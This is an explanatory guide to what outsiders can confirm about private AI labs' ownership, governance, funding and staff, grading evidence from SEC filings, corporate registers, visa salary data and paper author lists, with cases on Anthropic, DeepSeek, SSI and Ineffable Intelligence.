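# What outsiders can verify about the people, money and governance of secretive private AI labs

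## What counts as confirmation when a lab says little

A frontier lab is a company that trains, or says it aims to train, some of the world's most capable AI models. Several of these labs are private, meaning their shares are not traded on a public exchange. Customers can test a lab's models themselves. But to learn who owns the lab, how many people work there, how much money it has left or who could dismiss its chief executive, outsiders depend on documents and what people choose to tell them, and some labs offer little of either.

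*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) found "systemic opacity in key areas" of the AI industry. The gaps it lists mostly concern the models: where the training data came from, how developers test before release, and what happens after release. Company and securities law largely determines how much the public learns about the companies themselves.

### Why a private company can stay silent

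A US corporation begins when its founders file a certificate of incorporation, usually called the charter, with a state. Shareholders own the corporation and elect a board of directors, which appoints and can dismiss officers such as the chief executive. The charter sets the share classes, each with its own voting and economic rights, and the bylaws cover procedure, such as how the board calls a meeting. People often hold shares through a fund, a trust or another company, so lawyers distinguish the registered holder from the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls the company.

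Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. "Public" refers to that purpose, not to trading on an exchange, so a public benefit corporation can be as private as any other company.

Disclosure duties in the United States depend mainly on how a company sells its shares. A company that offers them to the public normally registers the offering with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and gives buyers a prospectus with audited accounts. A company that sells to a limited group of investors can use an exemption instead. Under Regulation D, the SEC requires only a short notice called Form D. It requires no filing for private sales under Section 4(a)(2) or for shares that employees receive under Rule 701. A lab can therefore raise billions from investment funds and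 pay its staff in stock while telling the SEC very little. The SEC warns investors that fraudsters can spread false information more easily when reliable information is scarce.

A private company does have to register with the SEC and start reporting once it is large enough. The threshold in the SEC's *Exchange Act Reporting and Registration* (2024) is more than $10 million in assets and a class of shares held by either 2,000 people or 500 people who are not accredited investors (roughly, people with enough wealth or expertise to buy unregistered shares). But the company may leave out of the count anyone who got shares through an employee compensation plan, so a lab with thousands of shareholding employees can stay private.

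A company that has sold shares to the public must file annual and quarterly reports, and its chief executive and finance chief must certify the accounts. It must also report certain events, such as a director's departure, a change of control or an amendment to the charter or bylaws, often within four business days. These filings appear immediately in EDGAR, the SEC's public database. Board minutes and staff lists still stay private.

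Anthropic's listing shows how much outsiders can learn in a day once a filing becomes public. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given the SEC a confidential draft, but outsiders could read nothing until the public version came out almost five months later, on 26 October. Analysts at PitchBook (2026) had listed founder control and the status of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the body of financially disinterested trustees that elects a majority of Anthropic's board, as "binary unknowns" that the prospectus would settle. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, used the public version to report revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of the year, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, found $417 billion in future leases of computing power and infrastructure. On founder control,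 the cover page of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) stated that a company owned by the seven founders would receive a single share carrying 50.1% of the general shareholder vote. On 18 November Anthropic (2026) priced 980 million shares at $83 each, and the SEC declared the registration effective the same day.

The labs that recur in the later sections range from nearly closed to fairly open. Starting from the closed end:

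- Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, publishes no accounts, and in August 2026 Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) still described its product as "mysterious".
- Thinking Machines Lab, Mira Murati's company, publishes research posts and sells a tool for adapting models, but releases no accounts.
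- xAI, Elon Musk's lab, sold a chatbot while its finances reached the public mainly through the press, until SpaceX absorbed it on 2 February 2026, a date that Wealth Professional's *SpaceX begins launch sequence with historic IPO filing* took from SpaceX's prospectus.
- DeepSeek, in China, releases models for anyone to download and detailed technical papers, with very little about its money.
- OpenAI describes its structure at length, but its draft prospectus remains confidential and, according to Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, its listing will have to wait.
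- Anthropic before 26 October 2026 explained its unusual governance in public and published no full accounts.
- Anthropic since that date has a prospectus that anyone can read, and now owes regular reports.

DeepSeek's place in the middle is debatable because it is open about its technology but not about the company itself. Judged only on ownership and funding, it would be much closer to SSI.

### Five grades of evidence

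Evidence about a lab comes in five grades, ranked by how close the source is to the fact and how serious the consequences of a false statement would be for the source.

The highest grade of confirmation is the filed record, a document lodged with a government body or court, usually with a penalty for false statements. Anthropic's prospectus is an example. The penalty matters because nobody certifies the contents in advance. The prospectus's cover page carries the standard notice that the SEC has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the document. Filed records typically fail by leaving things out. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* covers a complaint from SOC Investment Group, an adviser to union-affiliated pension funds, about missing information on xAI in SpaceX's filing. SOC owns no SpaceX stock and had criticised the company's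 governance before, so this is a critic's allegation, but readers can check it against the filing.

A company statement is what the lab says about itself on its site, in interviews or in posts by its leaders. In April 2026 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that the company was already "acting with the good hygiene of a public company", for instance in how it measured revenue. Outsiders could not check the remark because OpenAI had not publicly disclosed how much money it was making, as ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026) noted two months later. The usual weakness of company statements is that the company chooses their subject, wording and timing, and can keep them too vague to be wrong. A plain statement about a dated event deserves more credit. For example, when OpenAI announced in June that it had filed confidentially with the SEC, the SEC would have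 known at once if that was false.

A counterparty statement is an on-the-record statement about the lab by an investor, supplier, customer or partner. Counterparties know their own side of the relationship, but they usually stand to gain or lose from it. In July 2026 the chip maker Nvidia took what *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) called a substantial stake in SSI. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he looked forward to SSI's discoveries on Nvidia's next generation of computers. This is strong evidence that the two companies have a deal, since Nvidia is a listed company and a party to it, but weak evidence that SSI's research is good, since Nvidia now gains if people believe it is.

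In February 2025 Bloomberg reported, citing one unnamed person familiar with the deal, that the investment firm Greenoaks would invest $500 million in SSI at a valuation above $30 billion. Reports based on unnamed sources are often right, but the source may want to push the price up, the terms may change before anyone signs, and readers cannot judge how much the source saw. SSI did not immediately respond when Fortune asked about the report, which is not evidence for or against it.

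The weakest grade is inference, a conclusion drawn from indirect data, such as a headcount estimated from online profiles. It fails when a second explanation fits the same data. For example, Nvidia had gained rare access to SSI's closely held research before investing, and 余 (2026) infers in the Chinese report *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元* (roughly "Nvidia spent $5 billion on Ilya Sutskever, father of GPT") that Nvidia seems to have confirmed important progress there. But according to the same report, SSI had mostly used Google's chips and would now move to Nvidia's. Winning a customer from a rival would also explain the investment.

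### Documents that make a fact and documents that describe one

Some documents, called constitutive documents, create the facts they state, so they cannot misreport those facts while they are in force. Under the Delaware Code, a corporation with more than one class of stock must set out in its certificate of incorporation, or charter, what the classes are and how many shares each may have. Filing the certificate also creates the corporation. According to FindLaw's *Delaware Code Title 8. Corporations § 106. Commencement of corporate existence*, the incorporators form "a body corporate" from the date of filing. So if the charter gives a share ten votes, the share has ten votes.

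A prospectus, by contrast, mostly describes accounts, risks, contracts and voting rights that exist independently of it. If the cover page gave the founders 50.1% of the vote but the charter in force gave them 40%, they would have 40%, and the company would have a serious legal problem. Anyone checking voting rights should therefore read the charter. Companies attach it to a prospectus as an exhibit. For private companies, the SEC points investors to the secretary of state where the company is incorporated, who may supply copies of the incorporation papers.

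A charter can confirm only what it contains, though. It can create a powerful share without naming the holder, who may have signed a private agreement on how to vote. In Anthropic's case, the founders' share belongs to a limited liability company, whose internal agreement determines how seven people decide on one vote. Charters also change, so an old copy may not show the current rules. FindLaw warns readers that even its copies of statutes may lag behind the current law.

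### A rule for calling a fact confirmed

An observer can call a fact confirmed when at least one of these conditions holds and nothing of equal weight contradicts it:

- a constitutive document now in force contains the fact;
- a filed record gives the fact in specific terms, and whoever filed it was in a position to know;
- the lab and a named counterparty, or two named counterparties, each assert the fact specifically and from their own knowledge.

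A fact that falls short of confirmation needs a weaker label. It is "well reported" if two reports with separate origins attribute it to unnamed sources, and "claimed by the company" if the only source is a company statement. An inference should come with its method and a range.

Nvidia and SSI have both spoken publicly about their partnership, which confirms that the deal exists but not its price. In the body of the Chinese article, 余 gives the $5 billion figure only as something reported, but the headline omits that hedge. The day before, Evertiq's *Nvidia to invest $5B in startup, accesses its 'closely guarded research'* (2026) had also stated the sum as fact in its headline. By late August, Globes was giving SSI's total fundraising as $7 billion. If that total includes the Nvidia money, the same doubt applies to it.

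The number of reports matters only if they are independent, which a reader can test by tracing each one back to whoever first supplied the information. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever's new AI startup*, reported the $30 billion valuation in Fortune and attributed it to Bloomberg, which had it from one person, so the two reports, and any others that repeat them, count as one source. A joint announcement is a single text, but it can confirm that a deal exists because each company answers for it. It adds no independent evidence that the lab's research works, since both companies want readers to think so.

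The grade also applies only to the document the observer has read, so a news story about a filing does not get the filing's grade. On 21 April 2026, The Next Web's *SpaceX's public IPO filing confirms Musk and insiders retain dominant voting control* (2026) described SpaceX's prospectus as public and put Musk's share of the votes at roughly 79%. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) reported the release of the filing on 20 May and put his share at 85.1%. The earlier number may have come from a draft or from a different way of counting shares. Either way, anyone who recorded it in April as coming from a filing gave the top grade to a figure from a news story.

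### True, still true, on paper, under pressure

The rule above is for deciding whether a fact is true. It doesn't settle three further questions, though people often assume it does.

A confirmed fact can go out of date, so any record of it should include a date. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five trustees who would choose a portion of the board, growing in time to a majority. Somebody who relied on that page in late 2026 would have missed the founders' new share, which Anthropic planned to issue immediately before its offering closed. Musk's 85.1% will also soon be out of date. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended version of the prospectus, leaves a blank for the percentage he would hold after the offering, because the sale of new shares would change it.

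Confirming what a rule says on paper requires reading the full text, including the exceptions. On the cover page of its prospectus, Anthropic states that the Trust "generally" has authority to elect and remove a majority of directors, and "generally" leaves room for exceptions. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance and written by people who worked on the design, mentions a safeguard that lets a supermajority of stockholders act without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority increases over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the relevant parts of the prospectus closely and concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. It is accurate to say that the Trust elects most of the board, but a reader who relies on that alone will misjudge who has the final say.

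No document can show whether a rule would work under pressure. In November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Sutskever, one of its six members, called this "the board doing its duty". According to Nolan, Sutskever expressed regret the following week, Altman returned, and Sutskever lost his seat. An outsider who had read all of OpenAI's governing documents the day before the dismissal would have known who could fire Altman, but not whether the firing would last. The best evidence of that is whether the holders of a power have ever used it against the founders' wishes, and what happened next. Where no such record exists, an observer can say only that the power exists on paper and that its strength is unknown.

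## Establishing the legal company, its founders and its officers

A lab's brand is often not a legal name, and several companies may operate under it. "DeepSeek" covers at least two, one in Hangzhou and one in Beijing. Anyone who wants a charter or a list of directors first has to identify the companies and where they are registered, then order the documents and list every person named in them, with the role and the date.

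### From the brand to the registered companies

The privacy notice is a good place to start, because EU data protection law requires a company that handles Europeans' data to identify itself there. The terms of use name the company that customers contract with, which may differ between Europe and the United States. Job adverts sometimes name the subsidiary that is hiring. A US trademark application gives the applicant's name, legal form and place of formation, although a company that wants to keep a product secret can apply through a shell company with no business of its own.

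Each name found this way can lead to others. A subsidiary's register entry may name the parent, and directors often sit on the boards of sister companies. Once a lab goes public, its filings list its significant subsidiaries.

Researchers need to search for Chinese companies by their names in Chinese characters or, better, by their 18-character unified social credit codes, because one English name can refer to several companies. Exovera's *DEEPSEEK (深度求索)* (2025), a profile compiled from Chinese records, uses "High-Flyer", the English name of the hedge fund business that DeepSeek grew out of, for companies whose Chinese names are 幻方 and 九章. A reader who searched by the English name could easily mistake them for one company.

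### What each register contains

The Delaware entries in the table below come from the Delaware Division of Corporations' *Frequently Asked Questions*, except for the price of a certified copy. That price comes from *Delaware Division of Corporations* (2026), a guide by Rho, a company that sells financial services to startups. The guide cites the state's August 2026 fee schedule.

| Register | What it contains | What it leaves out | Cost |
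|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware | Free search: name, file number, formation date, registered agent. On order: the charter and its amendments. Annual reports name the directors | Shareholders, bylaws, the internal agreements of limited liability companies | $10 for status, $20 with filing history, $50 plus $2 a page for a certified copy |
| Nevada | Officers and directors, from an annual list | Shareholders, bylaws | Free search; copies $2 a page, $30 to certify |
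| California | Chief executive, secretary and finance chief, from the statement of information | Shareholders; directors of companies formed in other states | Free |
| UK (Companies House) | Directors, shareholders, people with significant control, articles of association, accounts | Private agreements between shareholders | Free |
| Israel | Directors, registered shareholders, charges over assets | The people behind a trustee or a foreign parent | Roughly 10 shekels for an extract |
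| China | Shareholders and their capital, legal representative, history of changes | Parent companies abroad, partnership agreements | Free |

Many US labs are Delaware corporations with offices in California, so it helps to check both states' registers. A Delaware corporation that does business in California must file a statement of information there, which names three of its officers but not its directors. The Delaware annual report names the directors but only one officer, the person who signed it. Neither document lists the owners.

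Delaware discloses the least about limited liability companies, which file no annual report. Anthropic's founders will hold their 50.1% vote through a limited liability company, so if they formed it in Delaware, outsiders will learn almost nothing about it from the state's register.

Reporters have already used Nevada's annual lists to identify one lab before its public announcement. In April 2023 they found an entry for X.AI Corp., formed the month before, with Elon Musk as director and Jared Birchall, who manages Musk's family office, as secretary. Musk announced xAI publicly that July.

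A foreign lab's Israeli subsidiary will usually have the parent company as its shareholder, so outsiders can often find the parent's exact name in the Israeli register. Israeli startups often place employees' shares with a trustee for tax reasons, so a single shareholder entry may cover the shares of all employees.

### How to order a Delaware charter

The free search gives the file number and formation date. The $20 report adds the filing history and is worth buying first, because startups usually rewrite the whole charter each time they raise money. The observer needs the latest restated certificate of incorporation and every later amendment, including any certificate of designations, which can create a new class of preferred shares. Older versions show when a right was added or removed.

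The Delaware Division of Corporations recommends requesting documents online, but it also accepts requests by post with a cover memo giving the sender's name and address. A copy of a 60-page charter would cost $170. The division also sells a short certificate of status for $50, which is easy to order by mistake. It confirms that the company exists but contains nothing about its shares.

A charter rarely establishes who founded a company. It names the incorporator, who signed the papers and is often a lawyer or an assistant at a law firm. Companies give the title "founder" to whomever they like, and no register in the table has a field for it.

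### Registers of beneficial owners

Beneficial-ownership registers are meant to name the people behind a company's registered shareholders. *Built and Owned* (2026), a study of Chinese AI companies by WireScreen, a firm that sells ownership data, shows how much registered shareholders can differ from the owners behind them. Moonshot AI's Beijing company has thirteen direct shareholders, none of them a government body. WireScreen traced the owners of each and found eighteen government bodies with a combined 18.1% stake in the company.

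The United States has no public register of companies' beneficial owners. The Corporate Transparency Act, which Congress passed in 2021, required many companies to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime office. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted every company formed in the United States. Only companies formed abroad that register to do business in a US state still have to report, and they may leave out owners who are US persons.

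The exemption changed little for someone studying AI labs, though, because the database was open to law enforcement and, under conditions, to banks, but never to the public. The Act had also always exempted operating companies with a US office, more than 20 full-time US employees and more than $5 million in sales, so OpenAI and Anthropic would not have had to report anyway. It might have covered labs with large funding and no sales.

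In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice struck down general public access to registers of companies' beneficial owners, and journalists and researchers now usually have to show a legitimate interest to see them.

Britain's version is free and open to all. UK companies must name their "persons with significant control", meaning anyone who holds more than 25% of the shares or votes, has the right to appoint or remove most of the board, or has significant influence or control by other means. Five founders with 20% each could all stay off this list, although the company would still have to name them as shareholders. The duty can also cover people who hold control through a foreign parent. If one person holds most of the votes in a private US lab, the lab's wholly owned UK subsidiary should normally name that person, so the British record may show who controls the lab, which Delaware does not publish.

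For years Companies House accepted most of what companies sent it. A 2023 Act gave it the power to question and reject filings, and since 18 November 2025 new directors have had to prove their identity. Existing directors had to do so over the following year, and people with significant control must too. The check links a name to a real person, but it can't establish that the person owns the shares for their own benefit or makes their own decisions as a director.

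### Ineffable Intelligence at Companies House

Ineffable Intelligence is a London lab led by David Silver, who previously worked at Google DeepMind. According to CorpSignals' *Ineffable Intelligence Ltd*, a commercial copy of the register data, the company was incorporated on 19 November 2025, one day after the identity checks became compulsory.

The Next Web's *Ineffable Intelligence names six cofounders, Fortune reports* reconstructs what happened next from Companies House records. George Rose, a Canadian entrepreneur, incorporated the company. Silver became a director in January 2026. Rose stopped being a person with significant control in February and resigned as a director in July. Anyone searching the register for Silver's name could have found the link to the company about three months before it raised $1.1 billion in April.

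The same search in December 2025 would have shown Rose but not Silver, and an observer might have dismissed the company as unrelated.

The register also complicates the company's account of its founding. In September 2026 Ineffable named six people as cofounders who had joined long after its incorporation. A spokesperson said that Rose had helped Silver get the company running before becoming an adviser, and that Silver did not consider Rose a cofounder. The filings confirm who incorporated the company and who served on its board, but they can't establish who deserves to be called a founder, so an observer should attribute that label to the company.

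Accounts will take longer. A new private company in Britain normally has 21 months to file its first set, so Ineffable's would be due in August 2027.

### DeepSeek, from the operating company to Liang Wenfeng

DeepSeek's main company is 杭州深度求索人工智能基础技术研究有限公司, or Hangzhou DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence Basic Technology Research Company. In January 2025, a partnership called Ningbo Cheng'en held 99% of its shares, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, held the other 1% directly.

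According to Exovera, Liang held 50.1% of the partnership, a second partnership called Ningbo Chengxin held 49.8%, and a small company called Ningbo Chengpu held 0.1%. Liang was also a partner in Chengxin, with Zheng Dawei, Li Huan, Chen Zhe and others.

To find Liang's total, an observer multiplies the percentages along each path and adds up the results. The missing number is Liang's share of Chengxin and Chengpu. Exovera prints 68.21% for both and 84.29% for DeepSeek, but attributes these stakes to the High-Flyer group. That label is probably wrong, since the group appears nowhere in the chain, and the figures fit Liang personally:

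- Liang's share of Cheng'en: 50.1% + (49.8% + 0.1%) × 68.21% = 84.14%
- Liang's share of DeepSeek: 1% + 99% × 84.14% = 84.3%

WireScreen's *The Essential Database of Chinese Companies* also gives Liang, and not the group, 84% of DeepSeek.

The register then changed three times in 2026. Liang personally paid in new capital in April. The first outside investors joined in July, mostly through a new partnership called Hangzhou Chengli, and a second group joined in November through another, Hangzhou Chengyan.

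| Share of the Hangzhou company | Jan 2025 | Apr 2026 | Jul 2026 | Nov 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ningbo Cheng'en | 99% | 66% | 60.2% | 49.7% |
| Liang Wenfeng, directly | 1% | 34% | 31.0% | 25.6% |
| Hangzhou Chengli | – | – | 8.5% | 7.0% |
| Hangzhou Chengyan | – | – | – | 17.3% |
| National AI industry fund | – | – | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| *Liang in all (calculated)* | *84.3%* | *89.5%* | *81.7%* | *67.4%* |

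Yicai's *DeepSeek Founder Raises Chinese AI Firm's Registered Capital* reports the April change. 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026) gives the July stakes of Chengli and the state fund, and the other two July figures follow from the capital that Liang and Cheng'en had paid in. 川观新闻's *梁文锋股权被稀释！深度求索工商变更落地，DeepSeek前五大股东曝光* (2026) lists all five shareholders after the 17 November change.

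The last row is based on the assumption that the shares inside Cheng'en have not changed since January 2025. Two later figures support this. WireScreen traced 81.6% to Liang in August, which is within 0.1 percentage points of the calculated figure. IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026), which is based on a check of the capital increase in China's official register, gives 67.42% for November, which matches the calculation exactly.

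Only Yicai's total for April doesn't fit. It puts Liang's effective ownership at 84.3% after the capital increase, but 84.3% was the figure before the increase. With 34% held directly and 84.14% of the remaining 66%, Liang would have had 89.5%. Perhaps the commercial database behind the report had updated the direct stake but not yet the total.

Chengyan shows how little an ownership percentage can reveal about who runs an entity. Its managing partner is Hangzhou Chengce, a company in which Liang holds 99%. *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026) reports that Chengce's share of the partnership fell from 83.33% to 0.0001% when 31 outside investors joined. Chengce remained the managing partner. The article also describes the investors' money as carrying no votes. The partnership agreement would confirm or refute this, but China's public register does not include it.

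Under the confirmation rule, the five direct shareholdings count as confirmed once the observer has opened the register entry. Liang's 67.4% is calculated from such figures and needs to be labeled as a calculation. It also covers only the Chinese operating company. WireScreen points out that many Chinese AI companies have had a parent registered abroad, often in the Cayman Islands, that files nothing in China.

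### Common mistakes with register data

The person named most prominently in a filing may not be the one in charge. In November 2026 DeepSeek's legal representative, the person who can sign for the company, was Pei Tian, according to 东方财富网's *DeepSeek增资至约1992万* (2026). Pei was also its executive director and general manager in early 2025, so this is a real job, but a reader who looked only at the legal representative would miss Liang. It is harder to tell who is in charge when a company has nominee directors, who act on someone else's instructions and often work for a firm that sets up companies for clients. Companies House lists a director's other appointments, and a person who sits on hundreds of unrelated boards is probably a nominee.

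A registered address can also mislead, because many real businesses pay a service to receive their official post. Ineffable had raised over a billion dollars, yet its registered office was in Altrincham, near Manchester, at an address that CorpSignals found was shared by 1,399 companies. A shared address therefore doesn't prove that a company is a shell or show where its researchers work.

One owner can also appear under several names. 川观新闻 ranks the partners in Hangzhou Chengyan individually and lists vehicles of Tencent, China Mobile and CITIC Securities as the three largest investors. IT之家 added together the stakes of three funds linked to the battery maker CATL and got 9.5653%, exactly Tencent's share. Researchers can also mistake two people with the same name for one person, or one person for two. Exovera's profile contains both a Zheng Dawei (郑达韡) and a Zheng Da (郑达), who are probably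 the same person, since some databases can't display the rare third character. UK records help tell directors apart because they include each director's month and year of birth.

A lab can also span more than one company, so one company's records may not cover all its staff. 东方财富网's *杭州深度求索人工智能基础技术研究有限公司3年增资15倍* (2026) reports that 46 people were insured through DeepSeek's Hangzhou company in 2025, up from 4 in 2023. Exovera had already counted 139 research and development staff by January 2025, so many of those staff were presumably employed by another entity.

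Registered capital does not show how much investors paid. DeepSeek's registered capital rose by about 3.5 million yuan in November, while press reports put the funding round at more than 100 billion yuan. Journalists can also misreport these figures. Yicai, for example, converted 5.1 million yuan to $746 million, a thousand times the correct amount.

Finally, filings can be out of date. A Delaware annual report lists the directors on the day the company filed it, so someone who resigned the next week may stay on the latest report for a year. A register's help pages can be out of date too. Delaware's help page lists the yearly tax on limited liability companies as $300, while Rho lists $400, based on the August 2026 schedule. The $10 and $20 search fees come from the same help page, so they are worth checking before ordering.

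### Checking a founder's career

Company registers can show that someone became a director, but not whether that person earned a claimed doctorate or led the project that attracted the investors. Outsiders therefore have to split a biography into separate, dated claims about the person's degree, employer, job title and credit for particular work.

Degrees are the easiest part of a founder's background to check, because university libraries usually catalogue doctoral theses independently of what the founder says today. Silver's thesis, on reinforcement learning and computer Go, is in the University of Alberta's collection. Exovera lists a bachelor's and a master's degree from Zhejiang University for Liang, and the independent evidence is a 2010 master's thesis on tracking objects with low-cost cameras. A missing thesis proves little, since many master's programmes don't require one and some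 universities restrict access.

Papers and patents show where a person worked and with whom. A paper lists its authors' affiliations at about the time of writing, and co-authors would probably notice a false one. A US patent names the inventors, who normally have to sign a declaration, and often names the employer that owns the rights. Both appear after the work, sometimes years after, so they are better evidence that someone was at a company than of when they left. To rule out a namesake, the observer can check whether the co-authors, subject and employer all fit the person's biography.

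Job titles are harder to verify. Archived copies of a former employer's staff pages sometimes help, and so can the employer, if it answers. Online profiles can't serve as a second source because their owners write them. The appointments of Ineffable's six new cofounders became visible when all six updated their LinkedIn profiles to show their roles, and the company then confirmed them to Fortune. This is about as strong as evidence for those roles can be, since only the company can grant the title.

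Claims about the past need more evidence. Junhyuk Oh, one of the six, was a joint first author of an October 2025 *Nature* paper that Silver also co-authored, so the two had worked together. Heather Gorham's profile says that she helped secure Ineffable's deal with Google Cloud. Google could confirm this, but it is unlikely to appear in a public document. Fortune described Wojciech Czarnecki in August as chief technology officer of a company called Fundamental, and in September as the head of Ineffable's science team. The Next Web noticed the conflict and could not tell whether he had moved twice within a year or one of the descriptions was out of date. Companies House records may not help, because a chief technology officer need not be a director. Until Czarnecki or one of the companies supplies dates, only his current role is confirmed.

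## Estimating and identifying the staff

Company registers name a lab's directors and sometimes its owners, but almost nobody else who works there. To estimate the whole staff, outsiders must rely on information that employees and labs make public for other reasons, such as finding a job, recruiting or getting credit for a paper. Each source covers some kinds of employee much better than others.

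### Sources and their biases

Many outside headcounts start from profiles on professional networks, mainly LinkedIn, where users name their employer. Salespeople and recruiters tend to keep their profiles current so that customers and candidates can find them. Researchers have less reason to, and some labs, reportedly including Safe Superintelligence, discourage staff from naming their employer. People who leave may forget to update their profiles, and anyone can claim to work anywhere. Similar company names also cause errors. A count for Thinking Machines Lab can include former employees of Thinking Machines Corporation, which made supercomputers in the 1980s.

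Late profile updates matter most at labs that hire quickly. In November 2026 the investor Paul Kedrosky estimated that median tenure at Anthropic was about nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). If that is right, profiles collected nine months earlier would miss about half the current staff.

Author lists on papers and model reports identify individuals more reliably, because the lab itself publishes the names. But they mainly cover researchers and engineers, and they can include interns, university collaborators and people who left before publication. Labs also set their own rules for authorship, so one may credit everyone who helped and another only the people who did the main experiments.

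Job adverts are a poor guide to headcount. Epoch AI, a research group, warns that postings show the roles a company wants to fill, not its current staff, and that one listing may lead to ten hires or none. Adverts are better evidence of a lab's plans. Epoch found that sales and related jobs grew in a year from 17% to 31% of open roles at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Adverts in California also show pay ranges, because state law requires employers with at least 15 staff to publish them. For example, a16z's *Careers at Thinking Machines Lab*, a page on an investor's job board, lists 48 openings, including one for a software engineer at $350,000 to $475,000.

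Office leases give at best a rough upper limit on the number of staff. Reporters and property brokers sometimes publish the floor area of a lab's office, and dividing it by the space per worker gives the office's capacity. For example, an office of 30,000 square feet would hold 120 to 200 people at 150 to 250 square feet each. But labs rent space for staff they haven't hired yet, sublet floors they don't need and let people work from home. The address on a filing also may not be the office's, as with Ineffable. The address on the cover of Anthropic's prospectus includes "PMB 90375", and "PMB" usually stands for private mailbox.

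Public announcements of arrivals and departures provide names and dates, mostly for senior people. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, January 2026) reported that several key employees of Thinking Machines Lab had returned to OpenAI within a week. Such news can correct an out-of-date list of a lab's leaders, but it is little help in estimating total headcount. Labs announce the people they hire, including those poached from rivals, but junior engineers' departures usually go unannounced.

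### Visa filings and pay at Thinking Machines Lab

Before a US employer can hire a foreign specialist on an H-1B visa, it must file a Labor Condition Application with the Department of Labor, stating the job title, workplace and salary. The department publishes the applications without the workers' names. As official filings, they are much stronger evidence of pay than an anonymous post on a salary website.

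In June 2025 these records showed what Thinking Machines Lab was paying before it had launched any product. Business Insider obtained the data, and Techflie's *Mira Murati's startup is dangling $500,000 salaries* (2025) reposted its article. The lab had offered three technical hires $450,000 a year and a fourth $500,000, an average of $462,500. The average was $292,115 for 29 technical hires at OpenAI (range $200,000 to $530,000) and $387,500 for 14 at Anthropic (range $300,000 to $690,000). Thinking Machines Lab declined to comment.

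Shibu (2025), in *This New AI Startup Led By a Former OpenAI Exec*, repeated the salaries a few days later but credited Business Insider, so the two articles count as one source. The applications provide a better check. Ellis' *Thinking Machines Lab Inc. LCA & H1B Filings*, a page from a company that sells immigration services, lists twelve applications with their case numbers. The salaries in the earliest four, filed between December 2024 and March 2025, average exactly $462,500. Readers can use the case numbers to check the page against the department's own files.

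Later applications are harder to interpret. In August and September 2025 the lab filed for two members of technical staff at $475,000 each, but for two others at $209,082 and $171,621. By August 2026, Ellis' *Thinking Machines Lab Inc. H1B Salaries* showed 37 positions with that title, with salaries from $96,678 to $550,000 and a median of $194,834.

The low figures may mean that the lab had started to hire more junior people, or they may be the "prevailing wage", a minimum that the government calculates for each occupation and area. The prevailing wage would explain why the figures are oddly precise for negotiated salaries and far below what the lab's adverts offer engineers. Employers must pay at least that minimum, but the application form lets them enter a salary range, and a website may show only the lower end. It is therefore safer to read a visa salary as the least the employer said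 it would pay.

The number of applications can also differ from the number of employees, because an employee who moves to another office may need a new application, a single application can cover several workers, and some never lead to a hire. Citizens and permanent residents don't appear in the data. Even so, the data show roughly 40 positions, which makes the company size of 11–50 employees also listed on a16z's page look out of date. Zero G Talent's *Thinking Machines Lab salary bands* gives a more plausible figure of 139 employees, but the site may be unreliable, since it classes seven of the lab's openings as jobs for aerospace engineers. Without a better source, an observer can say only that the lab probably has more than 50 staff.

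Visa data also leave out bonuses and stock, which can be worth more than the salary. Anthropic spent $3.152 billion on personnel in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Divided among the 5,300 people who worked there in September, that is about $99,000 each per month. The true average must have been higher because the staff was smaller in the first half of the year, and *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (Hale, 2026) puts it above $100,000. The average visa salary of $387,500 is about $32,000 a month. The two figures are a year apart and cover different groups of employees, but stock awards probably explain much of the gap.

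### The Hoover study of DeepSeek's authors

DeepSeek says little about its staff but puts long author lists on its papers. Zegart and Johnston (2025) used these lists to study where the company's researchers had trained and worked. The Hoover Institution, a policy research centre at Stanford University, published their study as *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*.

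Zegart and Johnston collected the names on five DeepSeek papers released between January 2024 and early 2025. The fifth paper had two versions with slightly different author lists, so they included everyone named on either. They then looked up each name in OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research publications, and downloaded the person's publications, citation counts and institutional affiliations, going back as far as 1989. They used scripts to sort each person's affiliations by date and trace moves between countries.

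They give the total as 223 authors, of whom they could review 211. Since they report that 11 people had no OpenAlex profile, the total was probably 222, which is also the number in the caption of one of their charts. Another 10 had a profile without any institution. For the remaining 201, the study found that:

- 197 (98%) had been affiliated with a Chinese institution at some point, and 111 (55%) had never been affiliated with one anywhere else;
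- 49 (24%) had a US affiliation at some point, which lasted one year for 31 of them, two to four years for 9, and five years or more for another 9;
- 171 had a Chinese institution as their latest affiliation, and 15 a US one;
- the Chinese Academy of Sciences and its many institutes accounted for 53 authors, Peking University for 21 and Tsinghua University for 16.

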